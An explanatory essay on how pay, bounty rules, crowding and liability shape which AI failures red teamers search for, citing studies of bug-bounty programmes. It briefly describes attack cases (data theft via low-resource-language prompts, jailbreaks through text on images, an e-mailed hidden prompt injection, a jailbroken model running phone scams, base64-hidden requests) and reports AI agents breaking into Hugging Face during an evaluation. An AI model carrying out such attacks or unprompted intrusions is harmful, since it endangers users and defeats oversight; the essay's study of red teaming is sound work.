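# How Incentives Shape What AI Red Teams Look For

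## What AI red teams do and who they work for

AI red teaming means attacking or probing an AI system to find its failures before other people run into them. A red team is made up of people, and increasingly AI agents, who are assigned, paid or invited to probe the system as an opponent would. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red for the enemy. American Cold War simulations kept the colours. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to test the security of classified systems, and the wider cybersecurity industry followed.

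When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red team" unless they had worked in the military or in security. Four years later, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 published red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. People carried out the attacks in 38 of them, and the other 190 described automated approaches. An automated set-up typically uses one model to write the attacks and another to judge the answers of the system being tested, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026).

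The phrase "as an opponent would" is slightly too narrow. Microsoft's AI Red Team also plays ordinary users who stumble on a failure by accident, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). A tester may play a scammer one day and a worried patient the next.

### How red teaming differs from benchmarks and security tests

Red teams adapt their tests to the system they are testing, whereas a benchmark gives every model the same fixed set of tasks and scoring rule. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts this as the main advantage of red teaming, since testers can design inputs for a particular system and search for its worst behaviour. It is also why incentives matter so much in red teaming. A benchmark's designer decides once what to cover, but a red teamer repeatedly decides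 where to look next, and pay or a deadline can influence each of those decisions.

Benchmarks are also limited to harms that somebody has already defined. When Microsoft's testers suspected that newer models had become more persuasive, they had to invent a test. They jailbroke a model into accepting a scammer's goal and connected it to speech software, which produced an automated system that could talk a victim through a fraud. Red teaming and benchmarking do inform each other, though. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI used testers' prompts against DALL-E 3, its image generator, as starting points for automated evaluations that staff could rerun easily.

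AI red teaming is closer to classic security testing, in which a penetration tester tries to break into a computer system, usually within an established framework and with a structured report at the end. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* describes AI red teaming as fragmented by comparison, with no standard method. There is also less agreement about what counts as a failure. Hardly anyone disputes that a stolen password is one, but whether a chatbot's answer about a drug or an election is a failure depends on a policy someone has to write.

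Definitions of "red teaming" vary. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reserves the term for stress tests of specific safeguards and lists independent evaluations separately. Bengio and colleagues apply it to any group assigned to search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. The wider sense is more useful for a study of incentives, because an evaluator who looks for dangerous capabilities also has to choose where to look.

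### Five groups of testers

Most people who can do expert red teaming at scale work for AI labs, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). Their employer pays them, managers and policy colleagues set their tasks, and their results go to the company's product teams. Microsoft's team had run more than 80 operations by October 2024. Other jobs are much narrower. One of the 17 practitioners in China interviewed for *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) worked on a four-person team at a large social media platform. Each member had a list of keywords to monitor, and the team's discussions stayed within those lists.

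Developers also pay contracted experts and crowdworkers, sometimes through an outsourcing firm. The developer or client writes their instructions and receives their findings, and the developer may publish selected examples in a system card, the report released with a model. OpenAI prioritised natural science, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour when it assembled testers for GPT-4, and misinformation and bias in images for DALL-E 3. These engagements can be very short. Feffer and colleagues found published exercises that lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks.

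An external evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models under a contract or other agreement. Developers, donors or taxpayers pay for the work. The evaluator usually proposes the tests, within the access the developer grants, and the developer usually sees the full report before the public sees an edited one. External evaluators include companies, nonprofits and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consultancy Accenture and the nonprofit METR among its evaluators. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, whatever their results, and some decline. The nonprofit Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

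Bounty hunters and contest entrants work without guaranteed pay. A developer or sponsor pays only for reports that meet published rules or for a high place in a ranking, so the rules define the task. The organiser sees every entry and decides what to release to outsiders. Some contests are open to the general public. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue that people with no training in attacks can surface failures that experts would not think of, for instance across cultures. In autumn 2024, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology enrolled 457 people in a public contest. Participants tried to get a meal planner to give harmful food advice, a travel adviser to make factual errors, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers. The thirty highest scorers formed the pool for a later in-person event.

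The last group is unpaid researchers, who include academics, hobbyists and users who notice something odd. Nobody pays them for the finding, though they often have a university salary or hope to publish the work. They set their own task, and who sees the result depends on where they send it, but many do not know where to send it. For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many researchers they spoke to had never heard of the channels that OpenAI and Anthropic run, and many jailbreaks end up on social media.

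### The kinds of failure they look for

A failure class is a kind of failure that a tester might look for. Seven of them cover most of the ground:

- Security breaches, in which someone obtains data or control that the system should protect. In one operation Microsoft's testers used prompts in a language with little training data to discover a product's internal functions. They then got the system to write a script that called those functions, and ran it to extract private user data.
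- Jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to refuse. One image-reading model in Microsoft's tests usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when the testers laid the instructions over a picture.
- Prompt injection. Here a third party plants text that makes a user's AI agent follow the planter's instructions. Bullwinkel and colleagues imagine a scammer who e-mails a hidden command to someone whose assistant summarises the inbox, and the summary then contains a malicious link.
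- False output, such as invented citations, which Ahmad and colleagues list among the things to check in medicine and law.
- Bias. A model might rank equally qualified job applicants differently by religion. Some forms get less attention than others: *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) mentions misgendering and coded hate speech as harms that worry marginalised users and that red-teaming procedures rarely formalise.
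- Flattery and emotional dependence. A chatbot might praise a ruinous business plan because its user is fond of it, or become the only confidant of a lonely person. The closest category in the experiments by Feffer and colleagues is psychological harm, one of the three risk domains they tested.
- Harmful actions that no attacker prompted. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests on the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

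The classes overlap, so any count by class depends partly on how people label their findings. The Microsoft data theft, for example, was a security breach carried out through prompt injection.

### The path of a finding

Suppose a developer hires a pharmacist to test a general-purpose assistant shortly before its release. She finds that after about twenty friendly exchanges, the assistant starts to agree with a user who wants to stop taking a blood thinner.

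Ahmad and colleagues describe how internal teams at OpenAI generally make the first decisions about what to test, since they know the early results and the expected capabilities. Outside experts can widen the list later. Testing therefore tends to target what the developer already worries about, such as reaching a threshold in its safety policy or causing an embarrassing headline.

During the search, if the developer counts findings, the pharmacist does better with single prompts, which might yield several findings an hour, than with long conversations, which yield one at best. Managers can also intervene more directly. Ren and colleagues interviewed a tester who had helped produce fake news of a weather disaster. The leadership first thought the material might work as social media promotion, but later angrily ordered a halt to the attacks. "They want the blue team to win", he said, meaning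 the defenders.

The effort of writing a report can also discourage testers from reporting a problem. OpenAI's testers usually document a prompt and its response, or a conversation, with a category and a level of risk. The pharmacist has found a slow drift over twenty turns that fits no obvious category, and she may not report it if writing it up takes an unpaid evening. Outside reporters face similar work, though the amount varies widely. Longpre and colleagues counted 7 fields on OpenAI's security bounty form and 53 on the one from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

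If the pharmacist does send her example, someone at the developer has to decide whether an existing policy covers the behaviour and, if so, whether the example violates it. If no policy applies, the team must decide whether to write one or change the model's desired behaviour. For example, testers of GPT-4o found that the model sometimes imitated the user's own voice without being asked, and OpenAI built mitigations and evaluations in response. But a finding that needs a new policy takes more work than one that fits an existing policy, so a reviewer with a long queue has a reason to prefer findings that fit. In a bounty programme, she might also have to show that the failure recurs in a set share of attempts, which is hard when the failure is a slow drift.

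Other people usually fix the problems a red team finds. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, while product teams have the resources to deal with them. Those teams may also have a launch date to meet, and in this case they may hesitate because users might like a less agreeable assistant less. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming becomes a performance unless organisations track each issue, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix causes no new problem.

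Publication is the last step, and the one where the developer has the most to lose. Ren and colleagues note that the risk to reputation gives organisations a strong reason not to disclose results. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the flaw reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when a competitor's model could plausibly have the same flaw. The pharmacist's finding might become a sentence in the system card, or it might stay in a spreadsheet.

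### What "little sought" means

Suppose the system card never mentions assistants that agree with patients who want to stop taking their medicine. The omission has several possible explanations, and only one of them concerns what the red team looked for.

A class of failure is called "little sought" when red teamers spend few paid or credited hours looking for it. Credited hours earn something other than money, such as a leaderboard place or authorship of a paper. The term describes only the effort spent searching, not whether the failure exists or how common or dangerous it is.

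Testers may also search for a failure and not find it. This is some evidence of safety, though it is often weak. Bengio and colleagues warn that bugs frequently escape detection, particularly when a red team has limited access or resources.

A failure can also be found but not published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an unusually open account of this. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of protecting information that could speed up other developers. The report assessed how far AI accelerates Anthropic's own research, which is not one of the seven classes, but a right to redact can hide a failure in the same way.

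Testers sometimes have good reasons not to look for a class of flaw. Larger models can often read instructions in base64, a scheme that turns text into strings of letters and digits, so an attacker can hide a request in it. A smaller model may not understand the encoding, and Bullwinkel and colleagues consider testing such a model for that attack a likely waste of resources.

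## How expected rewards decide which flaws are worth seeking

A low chance of success, as with base64 attacks on a small model, is only one reason to skip a search. Someone who works for bounties also has to consider whether the programme will accept a report and how much it will pay. A simple formula combines these considerations:

expected pay per hour = p × a × B / h

Here p is the chance that the tester finds a flaw of a given class within h hours, a is the chance that the programme accepts the report, and B is the reward for an accepted report. The figures below are invented.

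| Failure class | p | a | B | h | Expected pay per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leak of user data | 0.1 | 0.9 | $10,000 | 40 | $22.50 |
| Unreliable hijack of an agent | 0.3 | 0.05 | $5,000 | 40 | $1.88 |
| Flattery of the user (excluded by the rules) | 0.5 | 0 | none | 40 | $0 |

The hijack is a prompt injection that works only some of the time, so reviewers who try to reproduce it usually fail and reject the report. A tester is three times as likely to find the hijack as the leak, but expects to earn only a twelfth as much by looking for it. Doubling the hijack's bounty would raise its expected pay to only $3.75 an hour. To match the leak, the programme would have to accept 60% of hijack reports instead of 5%, or pay $60,000 for each one it accepts. Flattery is the easiest of the three to find, but no bounty would make it worth looking for while the programme rejects every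 report of it.

The averages also hide a lot of risk. A tester who spends 40 hours on the leak has a 9% chance of being paid, or about one payment for every 440 hours of work. Someone with rent due might prefer smaller flaws that turn up more often. Akgul and colleagues (2023) interviewed some bounty hunters who reason this way for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*. Three hunters who specialised in severe bugs wanted large rewards for them and cared less about the rest. Three others mainly compared what programmes paid for low- and medium-severity bugs, because they thought they were unlikely to find a critical one.

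### Rivals and duplicate reports

The table assumes the tester works alone. Bounty programmes usually pay only the first person to report a flaw and treat later reports as duplicates. Sridhar and Ng (2021) point out in *Hacking for good* that bounty hunters barely coordinate, so two of them can easily work on the same flaw. Slow repairs make duplicates more likely, because the flaw stays in the code for the next person to find.

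Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023), in *Crowdsearch*, model this kind of contest. Suppose n people search for one flaw, each finds it with probability q, and the organiser gives the prize to one of the finders at random. Each searcher's chance of winning is then

(1 − (1 − q)ⁿ) / n

The numerator is the chance that at least one person finds the flaw. Dividing by n splits that chance equally among the searchers. For the invented data leak, where q is 0.1, the formula gives the following values.

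| Testers looking for the leak | Chance that someone finds it | Each tester's chance of winning | Expected pay per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | $22.50 |
| 5 | 41% | 8.2% | $18.43 |
| 20 | 88% | 4.4% | $9.88 |
| 50 | 99% | 2.0% | $4.48 |

Suppose a lone searcher could earn $10 an hour looking for another class of flaw, such as jailbreaks. The twentieth person would then earn more by looking for jailbreaks than by joining the nineteen already looking for the leak. Crowding therefore moves effort from the best-paid class to the next best, but much less of it to the badly paid ones. Without the jailbreak option, about 120 people would have to be looking for the leak before the unreliable hijack paid as well, and flattery would still pay nothing.

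The developer would often want testers to switch to other flaws sooner than they do. Once twenty testers are looking for the leak, another one raises the chance that somebody finds it by about one percentage point. The same tester could raise the chance of finding the hijack from zero to 30%. But testers earn nothing for improving the developer's coverage, so they don't take this difference into account.

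Testers can also respond to rivals by working harder. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models a hunter's chance of finding a flaw first as their own effort divided by everyone's effort, including that of criminals looking for it. Someone who works 40 hours against nine rivals who do the same has a 10% chance. Working 80 hours raises that chance to about 18% and lowers each rival's to about 9%.

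Inviting more people to search can even make a discovery less likely. Gersbach and colleagues show that potential searchers may stay away when they expect too many competitors, and that their absence can outweigh the benefit of inviting more people. In their model, even an unlimited crowd does not guarantee a discovery unless some people lose nothing by searching, for instance because they enjoy it.

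The Covid pandemic was a natural experiment in crowding. Many security researchers lost their jobs or went on leave in 2020, and *The Simple Economics of an External Shock* (Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues, 2022) found that both submissions and new researchers increased on Bugcrowd, a platform that hosts bounty programmes. The study compared March to May in each year from 2017 to 2021, according to a summary by CEPR, the economics research network that published it. Valid duplicate reports rose disproportionately, as *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) notes. Zrahia and colleagues conclude that testers would have found many more distinct flaws if more firms had opened programmes. An AI developer that starts to reward a neglected failure class might get a similar benefit, because some testers could search there instead of duplicating each other's work.

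The Crowdsearch model probably overstates the waste, though, because it has only one flaw, which every searcher is equally likely to find, whereas real testers differ. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, another bounty platform, and found that doubling the number of researchers was associated with about 2.1 times as many bugs. They argue that each person brings a different mix of skills and habits, and soon runs out of bugs they can find with it. Testers who all use the same AI tool are probably closer to the model's identical searchers, and more likely to file duplicates.

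### Falling returns and new programmes

The chance of finding a flaw also changes as a programme ages. Maillart and colleagues found that discoveries peaked within weeks of a launch and then declined roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. On that curve, the rate in week ten is about 40% of the rate in week one, and after a year it is about 20%. Twitter's programme was one exception, with an almost constant rate.

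For a researcher who stayed with one programme, later bugs earned more on average, but not enough to make up for the difficulty of finding them. Cumulative reward grew as k^1.40, where k is the number of bugs found so far, while the probability of reaching that number fell as k^−1.85. Their product, the expected payoff, fell as k^−0.45, so at the tenth bug it was about 35% of what it was at the first. For a researcher who moved between programmes, the expected payoff rose slowly with k. Neither calculation includes the cost of searching, which Maillart and colleagues couldn't observe.

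It therefore made sense for hunters to leave when a new programme opened. In the simplest regression by Maillart and colleagues, each programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. Sridhar and Ng, however, found no statistically significant effect of new launches in a larger HackerOne dataset that included private, invitation-only programmes. They suggest that reverse causality might have affected the earlier result, since firms may open programmes when they see others receiving many reports. But that would tend to make launches and reports rise together, which would hide a loss to older programmes, not create one. The studies also cover different programmes, and private ones may have a more stable group of testers. It is still unclear how many reports new programmes take from old ones.

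The decline with age is better supported, because both studies find it. Sridhar and Ng estimate that a relatively old programme, at the 75th percentile of age, receives 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than one at the 25th percentile, which is a large difference when the median programme receives four. Letting hunters examine more code might slow the decline. Maillart and colleagues suggest directing hunters to major software updates, perhaps with a temporary increase in rewards. An AI developer could do something similar when a model gains a new ability, such as controlling a web browser.

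### When reports become cheap

AI tools reduce h, the hours a search takes. If a tool cut the invented leak search from 40 hours to 4, a lone tester's expected pay would rise from $22.50 to $225 an hour, and many others would soon join in. The tools also let people quickly submit reports that are unlikely to be right, and someone still has to read each one. A report with a 1% chance of earning a $500 bounty is worth an average of $5 to its sender, which is a good return on a minute's work.

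According to Oyama and colleagues, Bugcrowd reported that its queue had grown by 334% in three weeks. They list the rules that platforms and companies have introduced in response. GitHub now requires a working demonstration of each bug. The platform Immunefi limits new researchers to one report a day until they have earned a payment. Cantina, another platform, takes a deposit with each report and keeps it if the report is spam. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026.

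Google took a similar step in October 2026, when it temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty programme. The company had warned in March about a surge of AI-generated reports, some describing bugs that didn't exist (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). By October, invalid submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). During the pause, even a good report of a product vulnerability had no chance of being accepted through the programme.

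Anti-spam rules also reduce what capable testers can expect to earn. If a mandatory demonstration adds ten hours to the leak search, expected pay drops from $22.50 to $18 an hour. Some demonstrations are impossible to produce responsibly. The security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, but reviewers wanted proof that the keys could be exploited, which would have required an actual attack. The reviewers closed the reports without paying.

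Oyama and colleagues built on the model by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang to estimate whether such rules help the companies that receive the reports. In their version, researchers join a programme only if their expected payoff covers the cost of taking part. Attackers never submit reports, so the rules don't burden them. In the main example, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. Those who remain search harder, but total effort still falls and attackers reach more flaws first. If reviewing reports costs the company nothing, its total costs rise by 9%. If reviewing costs are moderate, the savings on reviewing almost offset the extra damage, and if they are higher, the savings exceed it.

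The break-even point depends on quantities that exist only in the model, so a real company couldn't use it to set policy. The model also assumes that the company leaves its bounty unchanged when the rules change. One result is still useful for AI developers. The more a company would lose from a breach, the heavier its reviewing burden has to be before the rules become worthwhile. A developer that worries about rare but severe failures therefore has more reason to keep reading mediocre reports.

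### How much testers respond to higher rewards

If expected pay directs effort, a higher bounty should bring more reports. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of supply, the percentage change in the quantity supplied divided by the percentage change in price. Sridhar and Ng estimated it from more than 3,800 monthly observations of HackerOne programmes between August 2014 and January 2020. At the median, the elasticity was between 0.1 and 0.2, so a programme that raised its bounties by 10% could expect only 1% to 2% more valid reports. For the median programme, that means at most one extra report a year.

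Sridhar and Ng think their estimate, which seems to count against the formula, is probably too low because they had no data on how severe each bug was. Severe bugs tend to be rarer and better paid, so a programme that pays well for a few difficult finds can look as if its high bounties achieved little.

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) separates different kinds of bug, using internal data on Google's main bounty programme. The programme had barely changed its rewards since 2013. In July 2024 Google raised the maximum for the top tier, which covers flaws in its most important systems, from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest tier unchanged. The study compares the eighteen months before the change with the six months after it.

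Google received about 37% more bugs a month after the increase, although the statistical tests could not establish that the higher rewards caused the overall rise. The response varied a lot by type:

- Top-tier bugs increased by three a month, with an estimated elasticity of 7.24. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 32.4, so the exact figure means little, but the response was clearly strong.
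- Reports that reviewers marked as exceptionally good rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, with an elasticity of 1.34.
- Bugs of high or critical severity rose from 9.9 to 15.3 a month. Since the average payment for them more than tripled, the elasticity was only 0.24, close to the HackerOne estimate.

The share of bugs from Tier 2, a middling category, fell significantly. This result is the most relevant to red teams because it suggests that rewards can change where people search even when they have little effect on the total. There was no significant change in any type of bug at two other Google programmes that kept their rewards the same, so a general trend is a less likely explanation. Wang and colleagues still allow for outside causes.

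Much of the response came from a few skilled people. Researchers who already took part in the programme found a larger share of the top-tier bugs than before. The number of newcomers stayed about the same, but a small group of them were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two types of researcher, professionals who depend on the income and go where the pay is best, and incidental researchers who come across a bug while doing something else and report it if the payment covers their trouble. HackerOne's managers similarly told Sridhar and Ng that beginners hardly respond to the size of the reward, while the best hunters respond most.

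All of these results come from conventional software, and the Google data end before AI tools became common in bug hunting. Nobody has run an equivalent study of AI failures, for example by tripling the reward for prompt injection and measuring whether reports of bias change. The Google result makes such a change plausible, but its size is unknown.

### Paying for what can be counted

A bounty hunter can ignore a class of flaws that pays badly. An employer can tell staff to cover everything, but a bonus for each finding may undermine that instruction. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), a paper about workers with several tasks, some of them hard to measure. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while critics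 expected teachers to drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

In the model, a worker divides limited attention among tasks. Spending time on one task makes it harder to spend time on the others, and the worker keeps shifting effort towards whichever task pays more for the next hour. A bonus therefore gets people to work harder, but it also draws them away from tasks without a bonus. If a neglected task is essential, the best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the employer can perfectly measure the task a bonus would reward.

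The mathematics is fairly simple for a worker who doesn't mind risk and has one measurable and one unmeasurable task:

best bonus per hour of measured work = B₁ − B₂ × d

B₁ is what another hour of the measurable task is worth to the employer, B₂ is the same for the unmeasurable task, and d is how many hours of the second task each extra hour of the first displaces. Suppose a red team's search for single-prompt jailbreaks, which are easy to count, is worth $100 an hour to the developer, and long conversations that might reveal slow drift are worth $80 an hour. Each extra hour on jailbreaks displaces half an hour of long conversations. The best bonus is then $100 − $80 × 0.5, or $60 an hour. If long conversations were worth $200 an hour, the best bonus would be zero. These figures are also invented, but they show why a developer can't choose a sensible bonus for one failure class by looking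 at that class alone.

A fixed wage works only if people do something useful without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers enjoy some amount of work and, up to that amount, don't mind which task they do, so they follow the employer's wishes. That indifference is doubtful for red teamers, because someone who became a tester out of love for clever exploits may drift towards them even on a fixed salary.

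Another remedy is to split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. A developer could pay outsiders for each data leak they find and have salaried staff investigate flattery, without tying their pay to the number of findings. Evidence from other industries fits the theory. For example, when it is hard to measure what each salesperson sells, electronics firms tend to employ their own sales staff instead of using independent agents.

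### Who pays when a flaw is missed

Unlike the employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, who wants every task done well but struggles to reward some of them, a developer may not want every class of flaw found, or may not want it enough to pay for it. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the security researcher Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. His best-known example is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively.

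Anderson argues that trouble is likely when the people who could protect a system don't suffer when it fails. An AI developer chooses the rewards and decides which reports to accept, so it sets both B and a. If user data leaks, the developer may face lawyers and regulators and lose customers. But if an assistant encourages a patient to stop taking a blood thinner, most of the harm falls on the patient, and the developer may never hear about it.

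Suppose the leak and the medical advice would each cause $1 million of harm, and the developer would bear $800,000 of the harm from the leak but only $20,000 of the harm from the advice. A developer that considered only its own losses would pay up to forty times as much to learn about the leak. Testers seeking the larger reward would then look for leaks, even if none of them had decided that patients matter less.

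Actual policies look somewhat like this. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) report in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* that data access is among the flaws AI vendors most consistently accept, and that hallucination is among those they most often exclude. Misplaced liability could explain this, but so could the difficulty of fixing each flaw. A company can usually close a data leak with a patch, but nobody knows how to patch a model so that it never makes anything up, and a programme that paid for every made-up answer might run out of money. A better test would be whether developers change their rewards after a court or a new law makes them responsible for a kind of harm. Without that evidence, Anderson's argument is a plausible explanation for part of the pattern.

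The same problem can affect people who test a product on somebody else's behalf. Under the older "Orange Book" scheme, the American government evaluated the security of products it was going to rely on. Under later European and international schemes, vendors paid a commercial laboratory to do the evaluation, so they had a reason to look for the most lenient one. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over evaluations under the international scheme, and considered none of the outcomes satisfactory. These cases are few and unrepresentative, since people rarely dispute an evaluation that went well. But an AI developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator has the same reason to look for a lenient one.

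### Motives other than money

The formula assumes testers care only about payment. Many also want to build a reputation, enjoy the puzzle, feel a duty to report what they find, or worry about who might get hurt. These motives don't all affect the search in the same way.

Reputation often has the same effect as a bigger bounty. In the model by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, finders earn money and reputation only when their reports are valid. A tester who wants public credit from the programme therefore still has reason to avoid the unreliable hijack.

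Curiosity is different because the tester enjoys the search whether or not anyone accepts the result. Suppose someone values the enjoyment of an hour of any kind of testing at $15. An hour spent on the leak is then worth $37.50 to that person, the hijack $16.88 and flattery $15. The order is the same as before, but the leak is now worth only about twice as much as the hijack, down from twelve times, so a small personal preference could change the choice. Unpaid motives therefore matter most for the classes that programmes reward least. Someone who finds flattery fascinating, or a nurse who has seen a patient follow bad advice from a chatbot, may look for an excluded failure without pay.

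It is hard to say how common such motives are. Sridhar and Ng conclude that money is not the main motive for most hunters, because they respond weakly to price. Participants in the study by Akgul and colleagues ranked money near the top, and those who rated a list of motives put reputation and other non-monetary rewards at the bottom. Yet eight of the interviewees had motives that mattered more to them than money. These findings are compatible if many people want a reasonable payment before they will write a report but don't search harder when the payment doubles. The study recruited people who already hunted for bounties, so it provides little evidence about people who test AI systems with no prospect of pay.

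The formula fits salaried red teamers least well, because they usually earn the same however many flaws they find. Their managers decide much of what they look for, and any reward for a particular finding comes indirectly, through praise, promotion or the satisfaction of seeing a product team fix it. They may still face a version of the acceptance problem. A tester whose reports about flattery lead to no action for a year may well start looking for something else.

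Finally, the formula assumes that testers know their chances. A bounty hunter can estimate the odds of finding a data leak from years of published reports, but has little evidence for a class of flaws that hardly anyone has explored. Most testers will probably guess from what others have found. If so, a neglected class can stay neglected even when it contains many flaws that the programme would pay for.

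## Scope rules and task instructions

Bounty programmes publish rules on what they will pay for. OpenAI raised its top bug bounty payout to $172,000 in November 2026, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, but that payout applies only to flaws within the programme's scope. Salaried testers and AI agents also work within written limits, usually in the form of task instructions.

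### How a scope document removes targets

*The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs* (Laszka, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) sorts the rules of 111 programmes on HackerOne into twelve kinds of statement. Some, such as a company's assurance that it values hackers, have little effect on the search for flaws. The statements that affect it most list the assets, the eligible and ineligible flaws, the prohibited actions and the proof required.

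The asset list names the systems people may test. Companies usually leave out websites that another firm runs for them, their customers' sites and anything that belongs to a business partner. ToyTalk, which made talking toys, invited people to attack its doll and playhouse but not the websites of its partner Mattel. These exclusions cause problems for AI products, because many run on another company's model. Piao and colleagues point out that the vendor may not control the model that contains the flaw, and that a researcher may not know which company to tell. If the vendor treats the model as another company's system, and the model's developer covers only its own products, a flaw that appears only when the product and the model work together can fall outside both lists.

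Many scope rules exclude a flaw unless it meets certain conditions. Under a table Google published in 2023 for its AI products, a tester could claim a reward for extracting a model's hidden opening instructions only if those instructions contained sensitive information. Recovering training data counted only if the data was sensitive and not public. Stealing a model counted only if the tester obtained the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model. Jailbreaks and invented facts in the tester's own session were out of scope.

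Google later opened a dedicated AI programme. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, it excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues but covers attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive data. A prompt injection can be the means of such an attack, so eligibility depends on the result. A tester who plants text that makes an assistant talk like a pirate would earn nothing, but might earn a reward if the text made the assistant forward the victim's e-mail to a stranger.

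When a programme prohibits an action, its testers miss the flaws that only that action would reveal. Many of the programmes in the HackerOne sample banned or limited automated scanning, which causes heavy traffic and many false reports. But someone who types every prompt by hand will rarely see a failure that occurs once in ten thousand conversations. Programmes also forbid testers to interact with other users' accounts. This is an important protection, but it makes emotional dependence very hard to study, because dependence develops in real users over weeks or months. Other bans are vague. Piao and colleagues quote a policy that prohibits any action that could harm the vendor's language models, which a cautious tester might read as a ban on most attacks.

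Proof requirements favour flaws that are easy to demonstrate. A tester who steals a file needs little more than the file as proof. Someone who suspects a model ranks job applicants by religion would need to submit hundreds of matched applications and compare the rankings, because one odd pair proves very little. Some AI vendors also want testers to suggest a remedy, which is hard for an outsider who can't see how the company trained the model.

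A finding has to satisfy every part of the document. The pharmacist whose assistant drifted into agreeing with a patient would easily satisfy the first and third parts, because the assistant is a listed product and she used only her own account. She would probably fail the other two, because few programmes list flattery as an eligible flaw and a drift over twenty turns is hard to reproduce.

### What AI vendors accept

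Piao and colleagues carried out the broadest study of these rules for AI. They took 264 AI vendors from product lists by Gartner, a market research company, and looked for each vendor's policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines. They found 168 documents, some just a contact address with a few lines of text. They also used archived pages to follow changes up to August 2025.

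Ninety-six vendors (36%) had no channel for reporting a flaw, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Model providers did better than average, with about half mentioning AI risks and only 8% having no channel. Data science and machine learning platforms did worst, with 68% having no channel, though outsiders may also find those products harder to reach and attack.

Piao and colleagues found that the most common approach, taken by 115 vendors, was to accept reports without updating the rules for AI. A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still fix them. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had such a policy but had fixed a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to run code through its agent. But such a policy makes the chance of acceptance harder to estimate, so testers who need the income have a reason to look elsewhere. Another seven vendors explicitly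 refused AI reports, and eight directed them to a separate form or address that paid no reward.

Among policies that did name AI flaws, acceptance depended heavily on the type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Policies that include it | Policies that exclude it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
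| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

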